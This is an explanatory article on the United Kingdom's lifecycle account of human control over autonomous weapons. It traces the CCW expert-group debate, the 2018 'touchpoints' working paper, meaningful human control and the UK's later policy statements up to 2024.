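# The United Kingdom's lifecycle account of human control over autonomous weapons

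## What is at issue when states argue about human control of weapons?

The United Kingdom's lifecycle account is a position in the international debate about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. British officials hold that people control such a weapon through many decisions, from the first statement of what the armed forces need, through design, testing, legal review and training, to the order to use it. They made this argument in a 2018 working paper and have restated it since. Critics want people to judge each attack, and doubt that decisions made far from the battlefield can replace that judgement.

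### Weapons that find their own targets

Suppose a crew launches a small flying munition towards a valley where it expects enemy armour. The munition carries a stored description of an armoured vehicle's shape, heat pattern and range of speeds. It circles for up to an hour, compares its sensor readings with the description, and dives on the first object that matches closely enough. The crew chose the valley, the hour and the type of vehicle, but not the particular vehicle, and at launch it could not have said which one the munition would hit, or exactly where or when.

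The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict, bases its definition on that gap. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), sensor readings and a generalised "target profile" trigger the strike, so the user cannot determine in advance exactly what the weapon will hit. The definition covers technology as crude as a landmine, as well as the guns that defend warships against incoming missiles. It excludes weapons that only steer themselves and software that recommends targets to a person. Most autonomous weapons now in service fire at missiles, radars or warships in places without civilians, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time.

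The Harpy, made by the Israeli firm IAI, is a real weapon similar to the munition over the valley. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, describes it in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). Its operators can launch it into an area without knowing where any target is. It searches for radar emissions and compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence signals. If it finds a match, it dives on the radar, but breaks off if the radar stops transmitting.

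How a government defines autonomous weapons affects what it can say about its own arsenal. Noam Lubell, a law professor at Essex, told the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) that Britain and the United States had at times given opposite accounts of the same systems. One said that it used them, but only under human supervision, while the other said that it had none and would never use them. Lubell added that both countries' definitions had since changed.

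### The talks in Geneva

States debate human control of weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. It has a framework text and, so far, five protocols, each on a particular type of weapon. The Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch told UN delegates in 2025 that its 128 parties include all the major military powers (*IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). Bruun records in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems* that the parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 and that a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has led the work since 2017. Under the mandate printed by the GGE on LAWS (2022) (lethal autonomous weapon systems), the group adopts its reports by consensus, so a single determined objector can block a sentence or a whole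 text.

The parties work under the same rule, and its effect was clear at their review conference in November 2026. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). But opposition from the United States, Russia and others prevented a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The conference instead told the GGE to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it will be binding.

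So delegates argue over wording. The GGE's chair, in den Bosch, has kept a "rolling text" of draft elements and revised it between sessions. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage" a target. Delegates had removed "identify" that May and then restored it.

In September 2026, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair recorded a further understanding. It distinguishes between planners picking out a specific group of targets themselves, such as a particular enemy formation, and planners giving the weapon a class of targets and leaving it to determine which members to strike. A weapon used in the second way still counts as autonomous, and this includes the munition over the valley.

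### Three legal rules, and the unit they apply to

Three rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, apply directly to a decision to strike. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, contains a version of each.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to direct force only at military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. An attack that is not directed at a specific military objective is indiscriminate and therefore unlawful. A tank is a military objective by its nature and keeps that status, but the status of some other objects changes. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then civilians again. A stored profile of a bus would match it equally well in both cases.

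Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule gives no formula for comparing the two. Attacking a tank may be lawful in an empty field but unlawful beside a full clinic, depending on the military advantage of destroying it at that moment.

The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, to choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

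The treaty places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and lawyers on most sides of the debate take that to mean people. Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on legal reviews of new weapons, argued for this reading in a 2016 background paper, *Key elements of meaningful human control*. The group said that a machine programmed to fire at certain heat patterns carries out a process that a commander has anticipated while judging whether a planned attack is lawful, and that the machine does not apply the law itself.

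The word "attack" matters because it determines how often someone must make that judgement. The organisation Article 36 accepts that one attack may involve several strikes on several targets, but insists that it must have some boundary in space, time or purpose. Military planners distinguish the tactical level of a local action from the operational and strategic levels above it. If commanders made legal judgements only at the strategic level, they could approve a large operation based on its broad expected results even if many of the individual strikes were unlawful.

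Autonomous weapons make that boundary harder to draw. One munition over one valley for an hour looks like one attack, but two hundred munitions across a province for a week might be one attack or two hundred. The answer determines whether a commander makes one legal judgement or many. The organisation Article 36 describes a similar problem involving a group of fighting vehicles. A single judgement may be reasonable while the group stays in a bounded area that the commander knows, but as the area widens, the commander knows less about what surrounds each vehicle. Article 36 concedes that the law alone does not fix the point at which a single judgement becomes unreasonable.

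Lawyers also disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC says it begins when the weapon is activated. If so, the crew must be satisfied at launch that every strike the munition might make, anywhere in the valley and at any time in the hour, would be lawful. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits on the weapon and where it operates.

Sari objects that the crew cannot complete its duty of verification before launch. The Lieber Institute article divides verification into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the object in law, and confirming that the object about to be struck is the one so classified. Before launch, the crew can settle that rocket launchers are lawful targets, but it cannot confirm that what the sensor later detects is a launcher rather than, in Sari's example, an ice-cream van. Sari concludes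 that the machine must perform part of the verification on behalf of people who remain legally bound by the result, because otherwise no weapon of this kind could be lawful. Under the ICRC's reading, people make every legal determination, but they must judge events that they cannot yet see. Both views rely heavily on work that people complete before launch.

### How armed forces choose a target

In practice a strike comes at the end of a sequence that military doctrine calls a targeting cycle. Sari describes the steps of NATO's joint targeting cycle in this order:

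1. Political guidance lays down which sets of targets the force may consider at all.
2. Staff locate and identify people or objects of interest (target discovery).
3. They assemble and characterise the candidates (target development).
4. They test the intelligence that supports each one (quality control).
5. They determine whether each candidate is a lawful military objective (validation).
6. They nominate the validated targets and rank them.
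7. Immediately before the strike, the operators who will carry it out confirm that the person or object in front of them is the validated target (positive identification).

For targets that appear at short notice, forces compress the same tests into a faster sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess.

An autonomous weapon leaves people in much of this process. For the munition over the valley, people have decided that armoured vehicles are lawful targets, built the profile and set how close a match must be. The munition takes over at the final step, matching a particular vehicle on the road to that category. Lubell described the difficulty to the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee by asking, "Where do you place the human?"

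### Meaningful human control

The organisation Article 36 coined the best-known answer, "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Its *Killer Robots* (2013) already contained the main idea, that a person always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission, so setting them cannot be enough for control to be meaningful.

The 2016 paper starts from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control whatever. And a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer has prompted it, without understanding the situation, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. Some control is necessary, then, and it has to amount to something; "meaningful" marks that threshold. The organisation offers four key elements:

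- Predictable, reliable and transparent technology. Users can expect the weapon to respond in certain ways, it is not prone to failure, and those who operate it can understand how it works.
- Accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use. The commander needs to know what kinds of object the weapon will treat as a target, what its warhead does, and whether civilians are near.
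- Timely human judgement and action, with a potential for timely intervention. A person activates the weapon while the information behind the decision is still good, and for longer missions may need some means of stopping it.
- Accountability to a certain standard, which covers the commander and also the wider system that produces and maintains the weapon.

The second element explains why campaigners care about area and duration. In surroundings of equal complexity, a weapon that operates over a wider area or for longer is less predictable, because people and vehicles move and the commander's aims may change. A commander may understand events better when a weapon spends an hour over open sea than when it spends ten minutes over a town. The paper does not say how much information or predictability is sufficient. Richard Moyes, who wrote it, presented the elements as a framework for states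 to work that out. The lack of a threshold is a weakness in a legal standard, though states have not settled the boundaries of an "attack" either.

### Two places to look for control

Some of the debate concentrates on the moment of engagement, when a person looks at the particular target and allows or stops the strike. It is then easy to identify where control lies and who exercised it. A different approach considers the weapon's whole life. For an anti-tank munition, for example, someone decides that the army needs a weapon against armour and not against people on foot, engineers choose the sensor, and testers measure how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank. Lawyers review the design, instructors teach crews its limits, and a commander chooses the area where it will be used. Each of these steps narrows what the munition can do, but none of the people involved has seen the vehicle it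 will hit.

Digital Watch's *The human-machine relationship* (2018) reports that, at a GGE session in April 2018, the analyst Larry Lewis said broader human involvement may be better than a human decision on the final engagement. This broader view risks counting too much as human involvement, and in den Bosch gave delegates a deliberately silly example by asking whether an operator who takes the device out of its box counts as human intervention. He answered "Probably not" and asked where exactly to draw the line.

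Supporters of meaningful human control also consider the earlier stages important. The ICRC called the life-cycle requirements in the GGE's 2026 draft report, such as testing in realistic conditions, essential to making human control meaningful. Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, want control before, during and after the use of force. But they also require people to control attacks at the tactical level, and they don't accept orders given at the operational or strategic level as a substitute. Under their requirement, a machine may not go on from one attack to the next unless a person has judged the next one and ordered it.

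Before 2018, British ministers promised that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control", as Lord Astor of Hever put it in a 2013 parliamentary debate quoted by Article 36. But a Foreign Office letter in Article 36's *UK should clarify policy, support new law on autonomous weapons* (2016) dismissed the "meaningful" standard as almost entirely subjective. Ministers also held that existing international humanitarian law and national legal reviews of new weapons were sufficient, and they opposed a new treaty.

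The campaign group Article 36 complained in its 2016 paper *The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems* that the UK government had not explained what human control would consist of. The government's 2018 working paper described this control as extending across the weapon's whole life. Such an account could strengthen human control over individual attacks, since every earlier decision limits what the weapon can do once a commander uses it. It could also weaken that control if it lets a state substitute those earlier decisions for a judgement about the particular attack.

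## What did the UK's 2018 working paper say?

The UK submitted "Human Machine Touchpoints", a paper setting out its view of human control in weapon development and targeting, to the GGE session of 27 to 31 August 2018. A touchpoint is a point in a weapon's life at which a person makes a decision that shapes or limits what the weapon does. The UK asked other delegations to set aside the definition of autonomous weapons and consider human control across a weapon's whole life. It also maintained that its existing procedures kept its new weapons within IHL.

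The paper appears under two document numbers. Hughes (2020), in the Lancaster doctoral thesis *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control*, cites it as CCW/GGE.2/2018/WP.1, dated 8 August. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists the same title as CCW/GGE.1/2018/WP.8.

### Why the UK set definitions aside

The Ministry of Defence already defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction" and of choosing its own course of action without depending on human oversight. No machine could do that. The munition over the valley, which only compares sensor readings with a stored profile, falls well outside the definition. Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) explains that ministers could therefore promise never to acquire autonomous weapons and still buy weapons with more and more autonomy.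 The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence and several MPs asked the government to bring its definition closer to other countries', but ministers refused.

Ministers had also wanted the CCW to settle the question. In November 2017 the defence minister Mark Lancaster said that "the task in hand is absolutely to get an internationally agreed definition". UNA-UK, a charity that campaigns for the United Nations, later used the remark to criticise the government.

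By August 2018 British officials had changed course. In a working paper quoted in *It Takes a Village* (Jayanti and Avin, 2024), they argued for a "technology-agnostic" focus on human control, meaning that delegations would ask who made the decisions about a weapon and what limits they set, whatever technology it used. The officials thought delegations might "never reach consensus" on "debated definitions and characteristics", whereas a focus on control would let them get on with the legal, ethical and technical questions.

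There were good reasons for this. In April the GGE's members had disagreed about whether autonomous weapons already existed and whether the word "lethal" belonged in the description. Technical definitions also go out of date. Even the organisation Article 36, a critic of the British position, advised the government in July 2018 not to rush into a new definition and to describe the necessary human control instead.

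But the UK kept its old definition at home, and even in Geneva. *Crunch Time* (2019), a survey of European positions by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, records British delegates repeating it during the 2018 sessions. They added that lethal autonomous weapons "do not currently exist", and that a weapon constrained by "bounded parameters" and human input is not fully autonomous. The UK's promise not to develop such weapons therefore still applied to no real weapon. A focus on control could make up for that only by setting a standard that real weapons might fail.

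### The concept note on human-machine teaming

Three months before the working paper, the Ministry of Defence published Joint Concept Note 1/18, *Human-Machine Teaming*. Joint concept notes explore ideas for the armed forces and are not settled doctrine. This one has a short annex on how to assess autonomy, which the organisation Article 36 read closely for signs that the UK's position was changing.

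The annex separates three ways of using the word:

- In tactical and technical contexts, even a simple mechanical device might count as autonomous.
- In ethical or legal contexts, autonomy implies agency, which no machine has or will have in the foreseeable future. The annex places the ministry's official definition here.
- As a relative description, autonomy is a capability to accomplish a particular task, and planners have to balance the work of artificial intelligence against direct human control, given the risks and efficiencies involved.

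The organisation Article 36 called the relative sense a "subtle" shift that created some distance from the official definition without replacing it. The shift mattered in practice because the relative sense applies to existing weapons. For example, it can be used to distinguish the tasks that the munition over the valley performs alone (searching, matching, diving) from those that remain with the crew.

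British delegates used this language in Geneva. PAX quotes them as saying that autonomy is a more useful concept "when considered as a relative capability to accomplish a task", and that programmers can vary it by changing the limits on different functions. They also said that "the level, nature and decisiveness of human control over critical functions" should characterise these weapons. In the talks, "critical functions" usually means selecting targets and applying force to them.

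The concept note's annex, however, is about how people and machines share tasks, while the working paper is about when people make decisions during a weapon's life. In July, the organisation Article 36 had asked for something narrower than either, an account of the control that people must keep when they identify targets and apply force "in particular places and at particular points in time". The British answer a month later covered a much longer period.

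### Where the word "touchpoint" came from

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), an international coalition that wants a ban on autonomous weapons, used the word "touchpoints" before the UK did. Its March 2018 briefing asked states to identify the relevant "touchpoints" of human-machine interaction through which they could ensure the necessary human control. It also urged states to define autonomous weapons as systems that operate without meaningful human control over the critical functions. The campaigners therefore treated touchpoints as the means of meeting a standard they had already chosen.

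The GGE's chair in 2018, the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill, used the word more neutrally. At the April session he showed delegates a diagram of "touch points in the human-machine interface", later known as the "sunrise" slide. The United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018) lists its four phases: research and development; testing, evaluation and review; deployment, command and control; and use and abort. A solid line on the slide indicated that national frameworks could cover every phase, while international or industry rules might have a more limited reach.

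Gill also asked a panel of five outside experts which touchpoints should interest the group and which were the most critical. The second question matters for any lifecycle account because people cannot work out from a list of stages alone what to do when one is weak or missing.

Some delegations proposed adding an earlier stage for national policies or the decision to procure a weapon, and a later one for assessing its use. Others suggested that accountability could apply at every stage. So most of the parts of the British account had already been raised in April, four months before the UK submitted its paper. British officials adopted the diagram as the framework for a national position. In the words that PAX quotes, it set out "various perspectives from which human control should be considered and influenced" so that the use of weapons would be effective, legal and ethical.

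### The stages

In *Human control for human rights*, Acheson (2018) reported from the August session that the UK paper added "national policies" to the beginning of Gill's diagram and "battle damage assessment / lessons learned" to the end. The GGE's final report then used a list with the same structure, numbered from zero. It credits the list to the chair's slide and does not mention the UK.

| Chair's slide, April 2018 | UK working paper, August 2018 | GGE final report, 2018 |
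|---|---|---|
| None, though some delegations proposed one | National policies | (0) Political direction in the pre-development phase |
| Research and development | As in the chair's slide | (1) Research and development |
| Testing and evaluation, verification and validation, reviews | As in the chair's slide | (2) Testing, evaluation and certification |
| Deployment, command and control | As in the chair's slide | (3) Deployment, training, command and control |
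| Use and abort | As in the chair's slide | (4) Use and abort |
| None, though some delegations proposed one | Battle damage assessment / lessons learned | (5) Post-use assessment |

Jayanti and Avin describe the British approach as "human-centric, through-life". It is human-centric because it focuses on people's decisions more than on the machine's degree of autonomy. It is through-life because it covers decisions made during acquisition as well as during deployment and operation. The paper also applies the approach across the Defence Lines of Development, the ministry's standard headings for everything a military capability needs, such as training, personnel and equipment. A missile with a badly trained crew, for example, would have a problem under the training heading even if it had passed every technical test.

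The reasoning depends on each stage limiting the next. The first stage is national policy, where governments decide what kinds of weapon they will develop or buy, and under what rules. Hughes borrowed this part of the British paper for a theory that places an autonomous weapon at the centre of four "layers of control": political, procurement, technical and tactical. In the outermost layer, a government's legal obligations, policies and strategic direction set the widest limits on the weapon's use. Hughes left out the rest of the British framework as too specific to UK policy for a general legal theory.

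The fullest 2018 description of the later stages is in the chair's summary of that year's discussions, annexed to the United Nations report. The summary gives the views of many delegations, not only Britain's.

During research and development, programmers write the algorithms, technical experts design or train the software, and engineers build the hardware. Delegations said the design must let an operator exercise control later. This is probably the clearest case of an early decision determining a later one, because no commander can call back a munition if its designers left out a radio link.

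Testing then produces the evidence that commanders will rely on. The final report says that, where feasible and appropriate, states must develop certification procedures covering "all likely or intended use scenarios". That is a demanding standard for a weapon that may encounter unexpected civilian vehicles. Delegations did not fully settle where the legal weapon review belongs. The April summary listed reviews with testing and said that research and development "could possibly" include them. The final report removed "reviews" from the name of the testing stage, and the annex included them in research and development without that qualification.

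At deployment, commanders define the weapon's mission. Delegations said that people must make the concrete decisions about when and where to use force, and that only people may redefine or adjust the mission. At the use stage, military personnel activate the weapon and monitor it. To do this responsibly, they need to know the weapon's characteristics, whether it suits the surroundings, and enough about the situation to make a conscious decision. Some delegations also wanted an option to override the weapon at every step of the targeting cycle, or at least while it selects and engages targets.

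Assessment after use can only affect later attacks, for example by revealing that the sensor mistook tractors for tanks. The British label suggests that the UK was interested in what the strike hit and what the force could learn from it, whereas delegations in the GGE discussed this stage mainly as a way to establish accountability. They suggested that a weapon's actions might have to be recordable, auditable or explainable.

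The UK's two additions are at the ends of the diagram. They make the account more complete but add no human decision close to the strike.

### What the British position implied for targeting

The paper's title refers to "targeting cycles" as well as development, and British delegates said more about targeting in their statements that year. NATO doctrine groups the steps of deliberate targeting into six phases. Digital Watch reported that an expert panel had explained these phases to delegates at a side event in April. Phase 5, mission planning and force execution, includes the strike itself. According to PAX, the UK told the GGE that more work was needed "to define the circumstances under which specific phase 5 activities" could pass to a machine. It wanted the group to establish which functions people must control and which they could delegate under other safeguards.

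British delegates therefore accepted that a machine might do some of the work in the phase that includes the strike. But they said that a human must direct the application of lethal force, and that a "minimum level of human control" is always necessary, however complex the environment. They held that the principles of IHL "can only be assessed and applied by a human", and that operators and commanders must be able to understand a new weapon's operating parameters. They also called for a record of who took each decision and how they judged the weapon's suitability for a particular theatre.

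Those limits are firmer than anything in the quoted passages of the working paper, but the one about human control is weaker than it sounds. The UK explained human control as the ability "to influence decisions on the use of lethal force". If influence is enough, almost any touchpoint qualifies, since an engineer who chooses a sensor and a minister who approves the budget both influence every later strike.

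If only people can apply the rules on distinction and proportionality, and a machine selects the particular target, then people must apply those rules before the machine selects it. In its statements, the UK doesn't explain how early people can make that judgement and still be judging the attack in question. The ICRC and Sari disagree about much the same point.

A presenter told the GGE about an anti-tank artillery round over which human control ends with the choice of a target area. Its warhead contains two munitions, each with heat and radar sensors that can scan an area 200 metres across. A munition that detects a target fires a metal slug at it; otherwise, the munition destroys itself. Nobody can abort the attack after the munitions have left the round. The weapon had been in service for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two states. The presenter argued that its precision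 gave it a smaller footprint than an ordinary explosive warhead.

This weapon is close to the best case for control through earlier decisions. Its designers limited the search to a small area, reviewers examined the design, and gunners chose where it would search. A rule requiring that people be able to intervene until the last second would prohibit the weapon, and forces might instead use shells that do more damage around the target. But this control depends heavily on the 200-metre limit on the search. A commander would know much less about a munition that searched a valley for an hour, even if it had gone through the same design, review and launch process.

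### The claim that existing procedures are enough

The working paper concludes that states need no new legal rules. In a passage that Jayanti and Avin quote, British officials wrote that the UK "already operates a robust framework" for ensuring that any new weapon "can be used legally under IHL". They added that each new weapon answers a particular military requirement, and that officials test whether it complies with international law at several points in its development. UNA-UK quotes the paper as treating existing international law as sufficient for the "design, delivery, operation, regulation and disposal of weapons systems". The charity welcomed the government's willingness to discuss how to deliver and assure human control, but regretted that it still opposed a treaty. The UK Government was still defending the existing legal framework in 2024.

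The UK argued, roughly, that every new weapon starts from a stated military need and so has a known purpose. Officials check it against the law more than once before it enters service, and accountable people then decide whether and how to use it. The UK concluded that since these steps apply to any weapon, they apply to autonomous ones, and a special treaty would add nothing.

The first two steps describe British practice, and there is no particular reason to doubt them. The problem is with the conclusion, because showing that a weapon *can* be used legally shows only that some lawful use exists. An anti-tank munition easily meets that test, since a commander could release it over a desert that is empty except for enemy tanks. Whether a particular launch is lawful depends on who and what is in the area at the time. The British framework may well deal with this through training, rules of engagement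 and the commander's judgement. But the passage about compliance testing covers the development of weapons, and success at that stage is not evidence that later attacks will be lawful.

Outsiders also had little way to check how robust the framework was. Delegates at the 2018 sessions said it was hard to assess the quality of weapon reviews because states had published only a few. Australia described its own review process in a paper for the August session. The quoted passages of the British paper don't include a worked example of an autonomous weapon going through the stages, or a case in which a review led officials to reject or change one.

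Jayanti and Avin tested the claim by inventing a future incident in which a British autonomous weapon kills a civilian during an extraction mission in Egypt, and interviewing 18 experts as if for a parliamentary inquiry. The interviews supported the British view that important decisions occur well before the final targeting decision. They gave less support to the idea that control across the lifecycle is sufficient. Jayanti and Avin recommended wider training in IHL and ethics for everyone involved, along with better reporting and transparency, and warned that financial and geopolitical pressure could erode standards. Such an exercise can find weak points in a system, but it can't measure how often the system fails.

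### Whether any stage is indispensable

In the passages that Jayanti and Avin, PAX and UNA-UK quote, British officials offer "perspectives" from which to consider control. They do not rank the stages or say that a weapon is unacceptable if a particular one is missing. A reader can use the paper to find out where people make decisions about a weapon, but not to work out how much control at launch would compensate for limited testing, or whether excellent testing could make up for a commander knowing little about the area. The UK's "minimum level of human control" might have answered these questions, but British delegates did not assign that minimum to any one stage.

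The GGE did not rank the stages either, despite Gill's question to the experts in April. By August the chair's summary had moved towards the distributed view. Some delegations thought that no single touchpoint could describe the human role and warned against a "silver bullet" such as a "human in the loop", meaning a person who must approve each engagement. The summary also states that spreading control across the touchpoints "does not mean a dilution of responsibility", because accountability applies at each one.

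That sentence addresses only part of the worry, because people can be held responsible for an attack without having controlled it. An army could name one officer accountable for design, another for testing and a third for launch, and investigators could later trace every decision, yet nobody might have judged whether this attack on this road was proportionate. The sentence also carries less authority than the rest of the report, because it is in the annex, which appeared under the chair's own responsibility, while delegations adopted the main text by consensus.

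The consensus text is more cautious. Its guiding principles state that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, and that states should consider this "across the entire life cycle of the weapons system". The text also requires accountability at all times and the use of any new weapon within a responsible chain of command. Its wording on intervention during an attack is much weaker. It states that human responsibility "could extend to intervention in the operation of a weapon" where IHL makes this necessary, and then only "to the extent possible or feasible".

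## How has the UK's account changed since 2018?

British officials still hold that people control a weapon throughout its life. Since 2018 they have added a standard for that control, which in 2022 they called "context-appropriate human involvement". By 2024 they said this involvement had to produce "meaningful human control", the standard that a Foreign Office letter had once dismissed as almost entirely subjective. They also say that people must be involved in the development and use of a weapon, but have not specified what anyone must decide at the moment of a strike.

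### Limits on time, place and targets

The 2018 working paper was mostly about the stages of a weapon's lifecycle. By early 2020, British delegates had also told the GGE what kinds of limits a person can set on a weapon before using it. *From "pink eyed terminators" to a clear-eyed response* (Moyes, 2020) collects these remarks from scattered statements. On the British view, people can exercise control through the target profiles a weapon uses, the time and area in which it operates, and the number of times it can apply force. For the munition over the valley, those limits are an armoured vehicle, one hour, one valley and one warhead. If the crew doubles the hour or sends ten more munitions, its single decision covers events it can foresee less well. The delegates added that design and training must make a weapon understandable to its operator, and that different settings may call for different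 limits.

This was more useful to a commander than a list of stages, and Moyes, whose organisation had coined the rival standard, agreed with most of it. He complained that British delegates always presented it together with the claim that existing law was sufficient, which put off states that might have built on it. He also used the British position against that claim. The UK could say that the law requires a commander to set the area and duration of an attack in order to judge it, but other states may read the same law differently, in which case the law is less clear than the UK maintained. The argument is good, but it doesn't show that a treaty is the only remedy. States could also narrow their disagreements through shared guidance, and the UK had already said that a code of conduct might have merit.

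Moyes wanted the government to set out its position in one place during 2020, under the GGE's guiding principle on human-machine interaction. In September the UK submitted a commentary on the guiding principles. That year it also submitted an expert paper, "The human role in autonomous warfare" (CCW/GGE.1/2020/WP.6), with a notice that the contents were not formal UK policy.

In 2024 the government twice referred readers to "the 2018 and 2020 UK working papers" for a description of its lifecycle approach. The reference probably includes the expert paper. If so, ministers were relying on that paper for the detail of their position, even though the UK had declined to present it as policy.

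### The 2022 proposal for a manual

The UK chose guidance over new law. In its *Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) document on the application of International Humanitarian Law* (2022), the UK proposed that the GGE write a manual on how international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, with agreed best practice for each stage of a weapon's life. Models for the manual included the Tallinn Manual on cyber operations and the San Remo Manual on armed conflict at sea. The UK wanted the manual to address concerns about autonomy while "preserving space for the legitimate development of AI".

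Officials adapted the outline from the "sunrise" diagram of 2018. They gave legal weapon reviews a heading of their own, where the 2018 diagram had listed reviews with testing, and they separated training and planning from deployment. Under each heading they put questions for the GGE to answer. A selection, in paraphrase:

| Stage in the 2022 outline | Questions for the GGE |
|---|---|
| Political control | Who should test or challenge a policy, and when? |
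| Research and development | Could the end user understand how the weapon is meant to work? How do project teams identify the necessary constraints? |
| Testing and evaluation | What failure rate is acceptable? What happens if a system fails a test? |
| Training and planning for use | How does training prepare people for uncertainty and a high workload? How much understanding is enough for them to trust the system to the right degree? |
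| Article 36 weapon reviews | Does a system that learns need a new review? How do the limits set in a review reach the rules of engagement? |
| Deployment and use | When might a commander want to abort? Where must human control be present or absent? |
| Analysis | How do forces assess damage and pass on what they learn? |

These are the right questions, and the one about rules of engagement is especially practical. Reviewers might approve the munition only for use away from towns, but that condition restricts an attack only if the crew receives it as an order.

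Officials said that they were not suggesting conclusions, and that the manual might just collect different methods where states could not agree. So four years after the working paper, the UK was still asking where human control must be present. It was also asking whether operational limits are needed, although its delegates had earlier described such limits as a way of exercising control. A charitable explanation is that the UK wanted other states to feel that the answers were theirs. But it could still have offered its own as a starting point, at least on failure rates or when to abort an attack.

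The outline's opening part, on the law, is much firmer. Officials wrote that proportionality requires "the individual taking a decision to attack" to appreciate the context and object of the attack before anyone can assess whether it is lawful. Distinction requires the ability to observe, recognise and exercise situational judgement. An autonomous system may help people take precautions, but they cannot hand the obligation over to it. On this account, whoever decides on the attack makes the legal judgement, and engineers and testers can only inform it.

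It is less clear what counts as the "object" of an attack. The crew at the valley knows that it is attacking an armoured vehicle, but not which one. The crew can make the judgement at launch if the object is the category of target, but no crew using this munition could do so if the object is the particular vehicle. The UK is very unlikely to have meant the stricter reading, because it would rule out weapons that British delegates defended, but the outline does not exclude it.

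Officials also wanted to divide ethical concerns by stage, so that ethics would not become an "intangible catch-all". They pointed out that an ethical problem in research methods is quite different from one in command accountability. This division is sensible for many purposes, but the most common ethical objection to these weapons doesn't belong to any one stage, because it is that a machine applies force to people without a human decision about them.

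### "Context-appropriate human involvement"

In June 2022 the Ministry of Defence published a policy called *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* alongside its wider AI strategy. The policy allows AI in weapons but requires "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets", as quoted in the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* (2026).

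This standard covers existing weapons, including the munition over the valley, because it applies to any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. The ministry's older definition covered only machines that could understand higher-level intent. But "involvement" is a weaker word than "control", since someone may be involved in a decision without being able to change it.

The UK government explained what it means by "context-appropriate human involvement" in its *Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (February 2024). "Context-appropriate" means that the kind and timing of human involvement depend on factors such as the purpose, the surroundings, the threat and the risk that the system will misbehave. An engagement at sea or a high-speed air defence system might justify more autonomy than a complex urban environment. "Human involvement" means that authorised and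 qualified people exercise judgement at many points in the lifecycle "to influence, direct or limit" a system's behaviour and effects. The government added that some of these people work well away from those who deploy the weapon.

The definition of the standard contains the lifecycle account. The 2024 explanation clarifies that the required human involvement is with the weapon and may come at various points in its life. Read alone, the 2022 sentence could seem to require a person's involvement in each selection and attack.

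### Geneva in 2023

In 2023 the UK used its lifecycle account to argue about what the GGE should produce. Several delegations had said that confidence-building measures, such as sharing information about weapon reviews, were no substitute for a treaty. The UK government's *Risk mitigation and confidence-building measures* replied that a treaty could not replace those measures. It argued that complex technologies develop quickly, so regulation has to fit the particular technology and how it is used. The UK wanted states to collect good practice from every part of the life cycle that affects compliance with IHL.

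They also conceded that such measures would not prevent states from agreeing a treaty later, and that a treaty would still need practical guidance to work. That seems correct, but it weakens the argument against a treaty, because if a treaty and a manual serve different purposes, a useful manual is no reason to do without a treaty.

Other governments had meanwhile adopted similar language. In a joint statement in May 2023, the UK and 51 other states welcomed a focus on an appropriate level of human involvement throughout a weapon's life cycle. In March 2023 the UK had co-sponsored draft articles, including one on preventing autonomous weapons that by their nature cannot be used in accordance with IHL. By then the UK's position included a category of unacceptable weapons, though existing law already forbids them.

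### What the Lords asked for, and what ministers answered

The House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems accepted much of the lifecycle account in its December 2023 report, *Proceed with Caution*. It wanted human control "consistently embedded at all stages of a system's lifecycle, from design to deployment", and added that this was "particularly important for the selection and attacking of targets". The committee thus ranked the stages, which the UK had avoided doing since 2018.

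They also thought it was difficult to set a minimum level of human involvement, because it depends on how complex and transparent a system is, how well its operator is trained, and where, when and for how long armed forces use it. They asked the government to show that its AI-enabled weapons would operate under enough human control to comply with IHL. They also asked it to show Parliament that it had an effective system of legal reviews, including a threshold for reviewing a weapon again. They wanted operators to have the training and confidence to override a weapon's decisions where necessary, and Britain to lead in setting standards for every stage of a weapon's lifecycle.

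Ministers agreed with most of this in their February 2024 response. They said they were committed to meaningful human control "through context-appropriate human involvement throughout the lifecycle", and they grouped the controls by time:

- Before use, the ministry has policy frameworks, risk management, testing and operator training.
- During use, it has targeting processes, limits set on the system, monitoring of its performance, and battlespace management, which means coordinating the forces that operate in an area.
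- After use, it has reporting, investigations and updates to the system.

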